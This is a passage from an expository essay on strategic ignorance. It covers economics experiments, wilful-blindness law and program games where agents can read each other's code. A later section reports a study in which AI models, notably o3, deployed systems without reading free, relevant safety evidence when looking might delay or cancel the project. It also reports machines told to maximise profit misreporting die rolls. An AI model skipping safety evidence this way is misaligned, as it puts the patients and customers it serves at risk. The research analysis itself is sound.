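The results broadly follow this pattern. Managers whose interests were far from the workers' seem to have learned from experience, since they monitored in only 9% of the later rounds. Given how people played, not monitoring brought these managers about 74 points a round and monitoring about 60. Monitoring would have been slightly worse even if it had cost nothing, which makes this a real case of strategic ignorance. The managers with identical interests who didn't monitor may only have been saving the 10 points that monitoring cost.

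Workers were right to worry about being overruled. When the manager's and worker's interests were far apart and a monitored worker gathered information anyway, the manager chose the option they preferred themselves 82% of the time. Fairer managers who had the information were not much more restrained, though some fairer managers may have decided not to monitor in the first place.

Some managers monitored when they had nothing to gain. In ten further rounds, a manager who didn't monitor learned which project the worker recommended but not what it was worth. When their interests were identical, this should have made no difference, because the worker had every reason to recommend the best project for both. But the share of rounds with monitoring rose from 29% to 54%. Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues see this as tentative evidence that people like being in control. If so, employers may find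 it hard to remain ignorant even when ignorance would benefit them.

### When workers resent being controlled

Monitoring also seemed to affect workers in ways that the money at stake doesn't explain. Monitored workers gathered information significantly more often than unmonitored workers when their interests were identical to the manager's, but less often when those interests were close but not identical, although the second difference was not statistically significant. Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues suggest that workers saw monitoring as support when both sides wanted the same thing, and as control when the manager might overrule them.

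*The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, describes an experiment in which a worker had 120 points and could give some of them up, with the employer receiving two points for each. Before the worker decided, the employer could require a minimum contribution of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment. Most workers gave less when the employer imposed a minimum. Many said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a restriction on their freedom to choose.

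A minimum still raises contributions from workers who would otherwise give nothing. If half of workers are like this, a minimum of 10 benefits the employer unless the other half cut their contributions by more than 10 on average. Whether control benefits the employer therefore depends on how many workers resent it and how much less they give in response.

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) later repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants. They mostly found a weaker negative reaction to control than in the original experiment, usually too weak to make control counterproductive. An employer who gives up useful monitoring only to avoid resentment may therefore be giving up too much.

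Neither of these experiments directly tests the value of ignorance, because the workers were reacting to a restriction, and an employer learns nothing by setting a minimum. Still, trustees repaid less to investors who had checked their record, which suggests that people can also take offence at being investigated. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, the subordinate stops trying because an informed manager would overrule them, even if the subordinate doesn't mind the manager looking.

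### Not seeing a partner's investment

Trading partners face a related problem called hold-up. One party makes an investment it can't undo, and the other then demands the gains from it. Anyone who expects this will be reluctant to invest.

For example, a café owner can spend 20 to refit a rented shop. Another year in the shop is worth 50 to the owner without the refit and 100 with it. The landlord then names a rent, which the owner must accept or leave, and an empty shop brings the landlord nothing. If the landlord can see a refit, the landlord will charge 100 after one and 50 otherwise. A refit would lose the owner 20, so the owner doesn't do it. The landlord gets 50, although with a refit the two together would have gained 80.

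If the landlord can't see inside, the owner might refit the shop and still pay only 50. But the owner can't do this every time, because a landlord who expected a refit would charge 100. In equilibrium, the owner refits half the time, and the landlord charges 50 40% of the time and 100 otherwise. Investment is higher than before, but neither side is better off. The landlord still averages 50, because the rent is sometimes too high and the shop stands empty, and the owner still averages 0.

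The landlord does better by inspecting some of the time. Suppose the lease allows an inspection with a 50% chance, and the owner must decide whether to refit without knowing if one will happen.

| Chance that the landlord inspects | Chance of a refit | Owner's expected payoff | Landlord's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 50 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 62.5 |
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 50 |

An inspection lets the landlord charge the right rent. Without one, the landlord charges 50 in 80% of cases, which gives the owner enough chance of a bargain to make refitting worthwhile. If the chance of an inspection were above 60%, the owner would never refit, because a bargain would be too unlikely. Lau (2008) studied this trade-off between encouraging investment and avoiding failed deals, and found that partial information can be better than either full information or none. Rogerson (1992) and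 Hermalin and Katz (2009) also analysed how hold-up depends on what each party knows.

The lease needs to bind the landlord not to inspect, because once the owner has decided whether to refit, an inspection can only help the landlord set the rent.

Complete ignorance can work much better if the landlord can lower the rent after a refusal. Faruk Gul showed this in *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem* (2001), in which a buyer makes a hidden investment and a seller makes repeated offers. If the seller can make new offers quickly enough, the buyer invests efficiently and the seller receives all the surplus. In the café example, the owner would almost always refit and the landlord would get close to 80. The owner would still gain nothing on balance, so only the landlord would benefit from not seeing the refit.

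Hold-up may also affect whether companies merge. According to Aghion and Tirole, Michael Riordan argues that information lets a company seize the returns on investments made by those who work for it, and that integration differs from dealing with an outside supplier in how much information the company has. A manufacturer that buys its supplier can read the supplier's accounts, but the supplier's managers may then have less reason to cut costs, because the manufacturer will notice the savings and claim them.

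All these arguments assume that a partner who sees an investment will exploit it. Some people reward it instead, but only if they can see it. Sloof, Oosterbeek and Sonnemans (2007) tested this in an experiment comparing observed and unobserved investments. When there was little scope for reciprocity, people invested more if their investment was hidden, as the theory predicts. When there was enough scope for reciprocity, they did not. In the café example, refitting openly is worthwhile if more than 40% of landlords would respond by leaving the rent at 50, so a landlord with a reputation for fairness has good reason to inspect the shop.

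## Avoiding information as an excuse for selfishness

People sometimes decline to learn how a choice affects someone else because it is easier to be selfish without knowing. Unlike an employer who tries to make a worker try harder by declining to hear why the worker failed, they are not seeking anyone's cooperation, and the person they harm may never find out that they avoided the information.

### The unpressed button

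*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) introduced the standard experiment, a dictator game with two options. In the baseline version, the dictator could take $6 and leave an anonymous recipient $1, or take $5 and leave the recipient $5. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74% of dictators chose the equal split.

In the main version, dictators knew their own payoffs but not the recipient's. The two possibilities were equally likely.

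| | Dictator gets | Recipient gets if interests conflict | Recipient gets if interests coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Dictators could click a button to find out which case applied. Clicking was free, and the recipient would not learn whether they had done it, but 44% did not click. Larson and Capra (2009), who replicated the study, break down the original results. The table shows how many dictators chose option A.

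| | Interests conflicted | Interests coincided |
|---|---|---|
| Did not click | 100% | 67% |
| Clicked | 25% | 90% |
| All dictators | 63% | 81% |

When interests conflicted, only 37% of dictators made the fair choice, half the share in the baseline.

Concern for the recipient's payoff cannot explain this. Suppose a dictator values each dollar that the recipient gets at α dollars. In the baseline, the equal split is better for this dictator if 4α is more than 1. A dictator who doesn't click should choose A, since the recipient can expect $3 from either option. Clicking changes the choice only if interests conflict, which happens half the time, so the information is worth

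½(4α − 1)

This is positive for everyone who would choose the equal split in the baseline. Only the 26% who were selfish in the baseline had no use for the button, yet 44% did not press it. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people in the baseline were fair mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

Larson and Capra wondered whether dictators stayed ignorant only to avoid an extra click or a short delay, or because they felt less guilty about doing nothing than about doing something. They ran a version with 54 students, half of them dictators. Each dictator had to open one of two folders, one that showed the recipient's payoffs and one that hid them, so both choices took the same effort. The researchers could not tell who had chosen what. 53% of the dictators opened the folder that hid the payoffs, and fair choices fell from 78% in the baseline to 22%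 when interests conflicted. The groups were too small for the exact figures to be reliable, but the pattern was the same.

A much larger set of data shows a smaller effect. The meta-analysis *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by Linh Vu, Margarita Leib and colleagues, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this type. On average, 40% avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when they had it from the start. According to the British Psychological Society, 8 of the 22 articles were unpublished, so the estimate does not depend only on results striking enough to be published.

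In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, Vu and Leib report that people who chose to look were 7 percentage points more likely to be altruistic than people who received the information automatically. They argue that this gap would not exist if people avoided information only through confusion, laziness or indifference. But it seems that indifference could also produce the gap. A thoroughly selfish person has no use for the information and may not bother to look, so those who do look would be more altruistic on average.

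### Protecting one's self-image

Nobody else in the original experiment saw whether a dictator had clicked to see the information, so the excuse could ease only the dictator's own conscience. It is odd that it worked at all, because the dictators knew they had chosen not to look.

Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, explain this avoidance with a model in which people care about money, to varying degrees about others, and about how kind their own choices show them to be. In the model, choosing not to know suggests that a person is unkind, but knowingly harming someone suggests it more strongly.

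Suppose there are equal numbers of selfish, mildly kind and kind dictators. Selfish ones care only about their own money. Mildly kind ones value each dollar the recipient gets at 20 cents, and kind ones value it at 30 cents. Both also like to think of themselves as kind. They value this self-image at 20 cents if their choice is typical of mildly kind people, 30 cents if it is typical of kind people, and nothing if only selfish people would make it.

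In one equilibrium, selfish dictators click out of curiosity and always choose A. Kind dictators click and choose whatever is better for the recipient. The table shows why mildly kind dictators do not click.

| Mildly kind dictator's choice | Interests conflict | Interests coincide | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A without clicking | 6.40 | 7.20 | 6.80 |
| Click, then choose A in both cases | 6.20 | 7.15 | 6.675 |
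| Click, then choose what is better for the recipient | 6.30 | 7.15 | 6.725 |

The 6.40, for example, is the sum of $6, 20 cents for the recipient's $1 and 20 cents for a middling self-image. Mildly kind dictators who clicked and found a conflict would choose the equal split, because taking the $6 would feel like something only a selfish person does. By not clicking, they avoid this choice. If dictators always knew that interests conflicted, two-thirds would choose the equal split. With the button, only the kind third do, and this drop is close to the fall from 74% to 37% in the original experiment.

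The model also has an equilibrium in which people think so badly of ignorance that nobody who cares about self-image chooses it. Theory alone can't show which of the two equilibria describes real people.

Grossman and van der Weele tested the self-image explanation in two experiments. In the first, some dictators could click to see the recipient's payoffs before choosing. Others first stated what they would choose for each possible set of payoffs and could click only afterwards, when the information could no longer affect their choice. Among those who could click before choosing, 54% stayed ignorant, compared with 26% of those who could click only afterwards. People who wanted the information only to make a better choice should have shown the opposite pattern. The result fits the self-image explanation, because someone who has already stated a selfish choice can no longer protect their self-image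 by staying ignorant. But stating a choice for each case may also have made people pay more attention to the payoffs.

In the second experiment, some dictators had to pay €0.50 to remain ignorant, and 12% (about four people) did. Of the 11 who chose ignorance when it was free, three said they wanted to avoid a bad conscience and two said they wanted to avoid "having to be nice".

Spiekermann describes another possibility, which he and Weiss had proposed. Some people may believe that they have to be generous only when they know that selfishness would do harm. If so, they may prefer to stay uncertain because they think the rule does not apply to them until they know, rather than because they want to escape blame for breaking it.

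### Inattention and weak motives

People who avoid information may not have been paying attention. Exley and Kessler (2021) tested this in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* by changing who received the dictator's payoff. The dictator, who makes the choice, got the money in half of the groups, as usual, while a second stranger got it in the other half. A dictator choosing between two strangers can look at the information and then be fair without losing anything, so protecting a good image gives them no reason to stay ignorant. The table shows how many people avoided the information in four studies, the first three online and the last with university students.

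| Study | Own money at stake | Only strangers' money at stake | Share of avoidance due to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 55% | 19% |
| 2 | 72% | 55% | 24% |
| 3 | 65% | 52% | 22% |
| 4 | 62% | 41% | 34% |

The last column shows the difference between the two groups as a share of the first group's rate, calculated from unrounded figures. The usual method, which compares avoidance with the rate of selfishness in the baseline, would give a share of just over half in the first three studies.

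Exley and Kessler then removed the conflict of interest by giving the first person the same amount from either option. About 45% of people still avoided the information, although over 90% chose the better option for the second person when they knew which one it was. Most of this avoidance seems to have come from how the researchers asked the question. When people had to say whether they wanted the information before they could choose an option, only 20% to 25% declined it.

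The pooled figure of 40% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people want an excuse. But someone who doesn't click because they aren't paying attention, and then takes the larger payoff, harms the recipient as much as someone who avoided clicking on purpose.

Serra-Garcia and Szech (2022), in *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance*, measured how much people want ignorance by putting a price on it. Participants chose between $2.50 for themselves and a sealed envelope that was equally likely to contain a $10 donation to a malaria charity or nothing. They could open the envelope before choosing, and the researchers varied the price of doing so from a $2 charge to a $2 reward.

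In their model, turning down a donation that is certainly there causes guilt, which reduces the value of the $2.50 to a fraction β of that amount. A selfish person who opens the envelope has an even chance of finding the donation and feeling guilty, so opening it costs

½ × 2.50 × (1 − β)

If β is 0.8, this comes to 25 cents, and any larger reward should persuade the person to look.

The results, from more than 1,500 people, suggest that the motive for staying ignorant is often weak. Replacing a small charge for looking in the envelope with a small reward reduced the share of people who stayed ignorant by 33 to 41 percentage points. The same change had less effect when the envelope contained money for the participants themselves instead of a donation. Most of the people who wanted to stay ignorant were selfish, and the incentives affected them most.

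Small incentives would also overcome laziness, so this sensitivity to price doesn't by itself show that people wanted an excuse. The amounts people paid are more informative. Online participants gave up an average of 40 cents to stay ignorant about the donation, but paid 83 cents to find out about a possible $10 for themselves. Those who paid for ignorance did not finish any sooner, so they don't seem to have been saving time. German students, however, paid an average of 38 cents to find out about the donation, so the desire for ignorance varies between groups.

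Telling people that most others disapproved of ignorance did not significantly reduce it. About a week later, people who had avoided looking in the envelope were also more likely to skip a video about the treatment of dairy cows, which suggests that people who avoid information on one moral question tend to avoid it on others.

Making information harder to avoid will not remove every excuse, because people can also adjust their view of what is fair. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez in which one person could propose splitting $10 equally, keeping $8, or tossing a coin to choose between those two splits. Although everyone had the same information, 81% of the proposers, who stood to gain from the coin toss, considered it fair, compared with 51% of the people receiving the proposals.

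### How others judge the person who did not look

Other people seem to accept ignorance as a partial excuse. Serra-Garcia and Szech cite a study by Krupka and Weber, who asked people to rate choices in the original dictator game from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Knowingly taking the $6 at the recipient's expense scored −0.71, while taking it without looking scored 0.18. People were harsher in the envelope experiment, where 72% called it inappropriate to take the $2.50 without looking.

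In *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2013) let an uninvolved third person punish the dictator after seeing the decision and its result. When the result was unfair, observers were more lenient toward dictators who had not looked than toward those who had looked and made the same choice. When the result was fair, they were harsher toward dictators who had not looked. Observers seem to disapprove of not looking, but to disapprove more of knowingly doing harm.

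A dictator who intends to take the $6 either way therefore has a reason not to look if someone may punish an unfair result. In Conrads and Irlenbusch's bargaining experiment, responders were more willing to accept €1 from a proposer who could not have known that the offer was unfair, which gave proposers a similar reason to avoid the information.

### Wilful blindness in law

Many crimes require knowledge, so without the doctrine of wilful blindness a defendant who took care not to know would have a defence.

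The US Supreme Court set out the requirements for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech*, the 2011 patent case. A Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, using a sample bought in Hong Kong that carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent. The court held that a defendant must both believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Neither carelessness nor knowingly running a substantial risk is enough.

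Most of the ignorant dictators would probably not meet this test. They knew only that they had an even chance of harming the recipient, which may not count as a high probability, and not pressing a button is hardly a deliberate step. Larson and Capra's dictators, who had to open a folder to stay ignorant, come closer to meeting it.

The same idea appeared in the trial of Enron's top executives. As Grossman and van der Weele recount, the executives argued they hadn't known of any fraud, although they had told the company's lawyers not to look into its accounting. The judge told jurors they could infer knowledge if a defendant had "deliberately closed his eyes to what would otherwise have been obvious to him".

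The doctrine of wilful blindness rules out ignorance as a defence only if prosecutors can prove that the defendant already suspected the truth. An executive who arranges early on never to receive bad news may not become suspicious enough to be liable. Once wilful blindness is proved, however, the defendant is as guilty in law as one who knew, whereas the observers in Bartling and colleagues' experiment punished ignorant dictators less than informed ones.

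### Two readings of the same refusal

The helper in the envelope game and the dictator who leaves the button alone both decline free information before deciding how to treat someone. The helper does so to show that they will cooperate however much they must give up, while the dictator does not want to know whom they harm. An observer who confused these motives might trust the wrong person or punish a generous one.

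Choosing not to look can hurt different people in the two games. The envelope contains the helper's own temptation to defect, so a helper who cooperates without looking may miss a large gain. The dictator's ignorance can instead hurt the recipient, whose payoff the button would have revealed.

Not knowing someone else's payoff seems to make selfishness easier. In the original experiment, Spiekermann reports, 86% of the dictators who did not click went on to choose A. Moradi and Nesterov (2017) ran a similar game in which some dictators could avoid learning their own payoff instead. Of these, 28% did so, and 80% of that group then made the more generous choice, which suggests that ignorance of one's own payoff can make people more willing to be generous.

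The following table applies both questions to some everyday cases.

| Fact left unread | What the person does next | Who pays if the fact is bad | More likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a favour will take | Agrees to help | The helper | Will cooperate at any likely cost |
| How long a favour will take | Refuses | The person who needed help | Did not want to help |
| Whether a cheap shirt came from a dangerous factory | Buys it | The factory's workers | Wants an excuse |
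| Whether a charity's work succeeds | Donates | The donor and the people the charity fails | Unclear |

It is unclear whether a donor who doesn't check a charity is being selfish. The gift is a real sacrifice, but not checking may protect the donor's pleasure in giving while people whom a better charity would have helped go without that help.

Often an observer can ask only the first question. The partner in the envelope game has to decide whether to stay before the helper acts, and so needs to know what kind of information the helper declined. This is hard to tell when one document contains both kinds. A factory audit, for example, may reveal both the danger to workers and the price of repairs. A buyer who leaves it unread might be about to pay for the repairs whatever they cost, or to place an order and forget about the workers.

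Some people decline information because they are following a rule. Hoeft (2022) gave participants in a modified dictator game an authoritative norm to follow. Whatever the norm required, they followed it without seeking information that they considered important when there was no norm. In such cases, not looking shows respect for the rule, and whether the other person can rely on that respect depends on what the rule says.

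Ignorance can also protect the other person from the chooser's bias. An examiner who covers the names on essays, for example, gives up the chance to favour friends. *Self-blinding and the benefits of willful ignorance* (Fath, Zhang and Larrick, 2025) discusses this practice as a beneficial kind of wilful ignorance.

### Delegating to machines, and machines that do not look

People can also distance themselves from a dishonest act by giving vague instructions to another person or a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so lying was profitable. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to report on their behalf. When they only had to set the machine's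 goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, between 12% and 16% were honest.

Someone who sets a goal of profit never has to tell the machine to lie, which resembles the moral wiggle room of not clicking. But the participants turned down no information, and they could easily guess what a machine told to maximise profit would do. The experiment shows that vague instructions make dishonesty easier, but it doesn't quite show that people seek ignorance.

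AI models can also fail to seek relevant information. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, gave four models the role of a professional about to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. They could inspect safety evidence first or deploy immediately. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and halting earned 0. The 900 scenarios varied the probability and severity of a problem, the cost of inspecting, and the ease of finding evidence. Each model completed every scenario five times.

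When a named report was directly available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%.

Some of the skipped inspections were reasonable. If a problem would certainly cause a failure, finding it in time saves 150 points, so inspecting is worth 150 times the probability of a problem. At a probability of 10%, that is 15 points, and a model should not give up 30 or 60 points to inspect. Skipping the inspection would then be rational ignorance, not strategic ignorance. But the models did not follow this calculation closely. Raising the probability from 10% to 70% increases the value of inspecting from 15 points to 105, yet it changed inspection rates by at most 21 percentage points. Severity had a much larger effect. o3 inspected 15% of the time when the possible problem was negligible and 89% of the time when it was severe.

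Tafveez ran a further test on 50 scenarios to find out whether models avoid evidence because knowing it would oblige them to act. When inspection was free and created no duties, all four models inspected every time. A 60-point fee reduced this to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3. Keeping inspection free but adding a duty to fix any problem had much less effect. Sonnet still inspected 96% of the time and o3 86%. When the duty came with a risk of delay or cancellation, Sonnet's rate fell to 90% and o3's to 40%, while GPT-5.5 and Opus still inspected every time.

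Tafveez concludes that the models were mostly responding to the cost of inspecting and to threats to the deployment, and that this weakens the case for strategic ignorance. That seems right if strategic ignorance means avoiding information to have an excuse for selfishness, as the dictators did. The o3 result is harder to dismiss, because o3 often left free and useful evidence unread when asking for it might get the project cancelled. This is closer to a company avoiding a patent search for fear of the legal consequences. But the pattern may depend on wording, since a similar warning in the main set of scenarios made o3 more likely to inspect.

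Another model sorted the models' explanations into categories and found no strategic ignorance among the reasons for skipping inspection. Nearly all of o3's reasons were about expected value. But the explanations are not conclusive evidence of why the models skipped. The models often cited the probability of a problem, which had little influence on what they did, and often left out changes in presentation that did affect borderline decisions.

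When a model skips the evidence and deploys, the reason in most cases seems to be the cost of inspection. When Tafveez removed that cost from scenarios where a model had skipped inspection, the model inspected in 91% to 100% of them. Yet the model's original behavior looks much like that of the dictator who takes the $6 without clicking, since it takes the action that earns points and its ignorance would hurt patients or customers. A failure to look therefore does not show a motive. As in Exley and Kessler's experiments with people, the evidence about motives comes from changing one feature of the situation and seeing who looks then.

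## Programs that could read each other's code and do not

Tafveez's models could inspect evidence about a system they were about to deploy. Software agents may also be able to inspect each other, because their owners could share their code. Game theorists study this with program games, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed in 2004. Each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and then chooses an action. Much of the work since then concerns the prisoner's dilemma, where reading code can let players who care only about their own payoffs cooperate.

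One short program is enough to show how. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe it under the name CliqueBot:

```
receive the other program's code
if it is identical to this program's own code:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other. If both players submit CliqueBot, the two texts match and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. A player could break a promise to act this way, but a submitted program runs as written, and the other program can check it before acting.

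One extra space in one copy of CliqueBot makes both copies defect. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") avoids this problem by searching for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates only if it finds one, so no program can exploit it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's, because Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both find the proof.

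A program can also predict another by simulating it, that is, by running a copy of it. If two programs both start by simulating each other, neither ever finishes, because every copy starts another copy. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld published a program that avoids this problem. A small fraction of the time, say 5%, it cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one copy cooperates without simulating, which takes about 20 steps on average, and both programs then cooperate. A program that always defects gets only 1.2 on average against Oesterheld's program, while one that cooperates gets 3.

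A program that never reads the other's code does much worse. If it cooperates with probability p whatever that code contains, the other player gets 1 + 4p by defecting and 3p by cooperating, so defecting is always better. The program must therefore defect every time or leave itself open to exploitation. It doesn't help if the other program reads, because a player who finds a program that always cooperates does best to exploit it. Cooperation needs both programs to read, and if either refuses, both players get 1.

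### When only one side can look

The prisoner's dilemma is an unusually favourable case for reading the other player's code. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) consider a wider range of cases in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. In these, one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. They assume that a player that simulates the other always makes the best reply, and that the simulated agent cannot tell a simulation from the real interaction.

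The main example is a trust game. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. The AI could make an honest profit of $50,000, to be shared equally, but Bobble might have instructed it to steal everything. The table shows gains and losses in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
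| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate the AI, she expects Bobble to defect, so she walks out and both get nothing. Now suppose Bobble shares the code, and Alice can pay a programmer 7 to simulate the AI. In equilibrium, Alice simulates five times in six and trusts blindly the rest of the time, while Bobble defects 7% of the time. If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would then be tempted to save the 7. Alice averages 16.25 whether she simulates or trusts blindly. Bobble averages 25 whether it cooperates or defects, since defecting brings 150 only when Alice hasn't simulated. Both do much better than when Alice walks out.

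Alice does not simulate more often when simulation is cheaper. If the price falls from 7 to 1, she still simulates five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but Bobble defects only 1% of the time. If the price is above 20, simulation is not worth it. At any positive price there is also a bad equilibrium, in which Bobble defects so often that Alice walks out without simulating. At a price of 7, this requires Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time.

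Alice's blind trust in the good equilibrium only saves her money, so it is not strategic ignorance. She would gain from a commitment to look, because if Bobble knew that she would simulate it every time, it would always cooperate and she would get 18.

The second example reverses this. Kovařík and colleagues call it the commitment game, and only the row player can simulate.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
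| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the row player can't look, the column player chooses Left, which gives them a higher payoff whichever row the other player chooses. The row player replies with Down and gets 2, while the column player gets 1. But if the column player knows that the row player will look, they can choose Right and rely on the row player to reply with Up. This lowers the row player's payoff from 2 to 1 and raises the column player's from 1 to 2.

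This can happen even if looking is free and voluntary. The original outcome is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If there is any chance that the column player will choose Right by mistake, the row player does better by looking, and a column player who expects the row player to look will choose Right on purpose. If someone paid the row player to look, the original outcome would no longer be an equilibrium. As in the demand game in Copenhagen, the row player wants the column player to know that they haven't looked.

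A row player who submits a readable program could instead let it look at the column player's choice, but write it to answer Right with Down, which would give both players 0. A column player who read this code would choose Left, and the row player would get 2 without giving up any information. Kovařík and colleagues exclude such threats by assuming that a player who has looked always makes the best reply. In the card game, Ann could also safely let her program look if Ben could read that it named a random colour whatever the card showed, and knew that she couldn't change it. Refusing information therefore matters most when the other side can't check how a program will use it, or when someone could change the program afterwards.

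In the third example, a joint project, the ability to inspect a counterpart hurts both players. One player proposes a start-up to another. If the second player accepts, each earns 100, and the second puts their share in an account protected by a four-letter password. The first player can leave the account alone or try to guess the password. A correct guess raises the first player's payoff to 200 and leaves the second with −10. A wrong guess sends the first player to jail, for a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, guessing is hopeless, so the project goes ahead.

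But if the first player can simulate the second player's choice of password for less than the 100 it would bring, they will run the simulation and steal the money. The second player expects this and rejects the project. Both would be better off if the first player couldn't simulate the second.

### What a program might leave unread

Another agent's code can reveal its plans, its private data, and its commitments about how it will respond to others. Whether refusing to look helps depends on which of these an agent refuses to look at and on what the two sides would otherwise do. The table compares payoffs in several games. In each pair, the first payoff belongs to the player who could look.

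| What is left unread | Game | Payoffs with looking | Payoffs without looking | Who gains from the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned action | Trust game, with simulation at a price of 7 | 16.25, 25 | 0, 0 | Neither |
| Planned action | Commitment game | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | The refuser |
| Planned action | Guessing a number from 1 to 10 | 1, −1 | −0.8, 0.8 | The counterpart |
| Private data | Joint project | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | Both |
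| Private data | Settling a lawsuit | 60, 40 | 50, 40 | Neither |
| Commitment to demand 99 of 100 points | Demand game | 1, 99 | 50, 50 | The refuser |
| Commitment to cooperate with a copy | Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | Neither |

Leaving the planned action unread hurts both players when only a lack of trust keeps them from cooperating, as with Alice and Bobble. It helps the player who refuses to look when looking would effectively let the counterpart move first and leave that player to adapt. In zero-sum games, such as the guessing game, where one player pays the other 1 depending on whether their numbers match, looking can only help the player who looks.

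The value of refusing to look sometimes depends on what the players would do without the information. Suppose two agents must adopt the same file format. If both choose format A, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. If the second agent knows that the first will look, it picks B, and the first follows and gets 1. By refusing to look, the first would get 2 if both then settled on A. But if both randomized according to the mixed-strategy equilibrium, they would often fail to match, and each would average only 0.67.

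It is best not to read private data when the reader would be tempted to use it against its owner and the owner can avoid this by staying away. The password is formally an action in Kovařík and colleagues' model, but it counts as private data here because the first player could use it only for theft, not to judge whether the project was sound.

Seeing other kinds of private data helps people reach agreement. For example, two firms are in a dispute over 100, and going to court would cost each of them 10. The defendant's evidence is equally likely to be strong, giving the defendant an 80% chance of winning the 100, or weak, giving a 20% chance. A claimant who can't see the evidence does best by offering the defendant 10. A defendant with weak evidence accepts, but one with strong evidence goes to court, expecting 70 after costs. The claimant gets 50 on average. A claimant who could see the evidence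 would offer 70 when it was strong and 10 when it was weak, and the firms would never go to court. The claimant would then average 60 and the defendant would be no worse off, so refusing to look would lose the claimant 10 on average.

A program that demands 99 of 100 points whatever the other program does will succeed against any program that reads it and makes the best reply. If everyone knows that the other program can't read the demand, there is less reason to make it, as Schelling argued about threats that never reach their target. A conditional commitment to cooperate, such as CliqueBot's, is different because it works only if the other program reads it.

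The program that demands 99 points also ignores its input. So in a program game, a player can refuse to read the other's code either as protection against the other's commitment or as a way to commit. If both players try this, they end up in a race to commit.

### Reading some things and not others

An agent can choose to read only part of its counterpart's code. In the joint project, the first player could safely learn whether the second intended to work hard, as long as the password stayed hidden. But the same file may contain both the useful information and the dangerous information.

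The lawsuit becomes harder to settle if the defendant's evidence contains trade secrets. The defendant might keep the file closed even when the evidence is strong, because the claimant could use the secrets. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton show that, under certain assumptions, programs that can reveal private information conditionally can reach efficient agreements that such information would otherwise prevent. In the lawsuit, the defendant's program might open the file only to a program whose code guarantees an offer of at least 75 for strong evidence and makes no other use of the contents. A defendant with strong evidence would then get 75 instead of the 70 expected from court. The claimant would keep 25 when the evidence was strong and 90 when it was weak, for an average of 57.5 instead of 50.

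An agent can also keep part of its behaviour hidden by acting randomly. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, consider a player who can learn how likely another agent is to take each action, but not which action it will take. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, simulation might reveal that a robot plays each move a third of the time, which doesn't help the player beat it. In the joint project, the second player can generate a password at random, so simulating them reveals nothing worth stealing and the project can go ahead.

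But hiding the random choice also gives a dishonest agent more freedom to cheat. In the 2024 paper's trust game, Bob's robot can earn 20 each for Alice and Bob, or steal 100 from Alice and give it to Bob. If simulation reveals only the odds, Bob can use a robot that cooperates just over 83% of the time. Alice is then barely willing to trust it, because her expected gain is almost zero. That gain doesn't cover even a small cost of simulation, so Alice never simulates, Bob defects and Alice walks out, as if simulation were impossible.

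Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially, for example by keeping her money somewhere safer but more heavily taxed.

| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Robot defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

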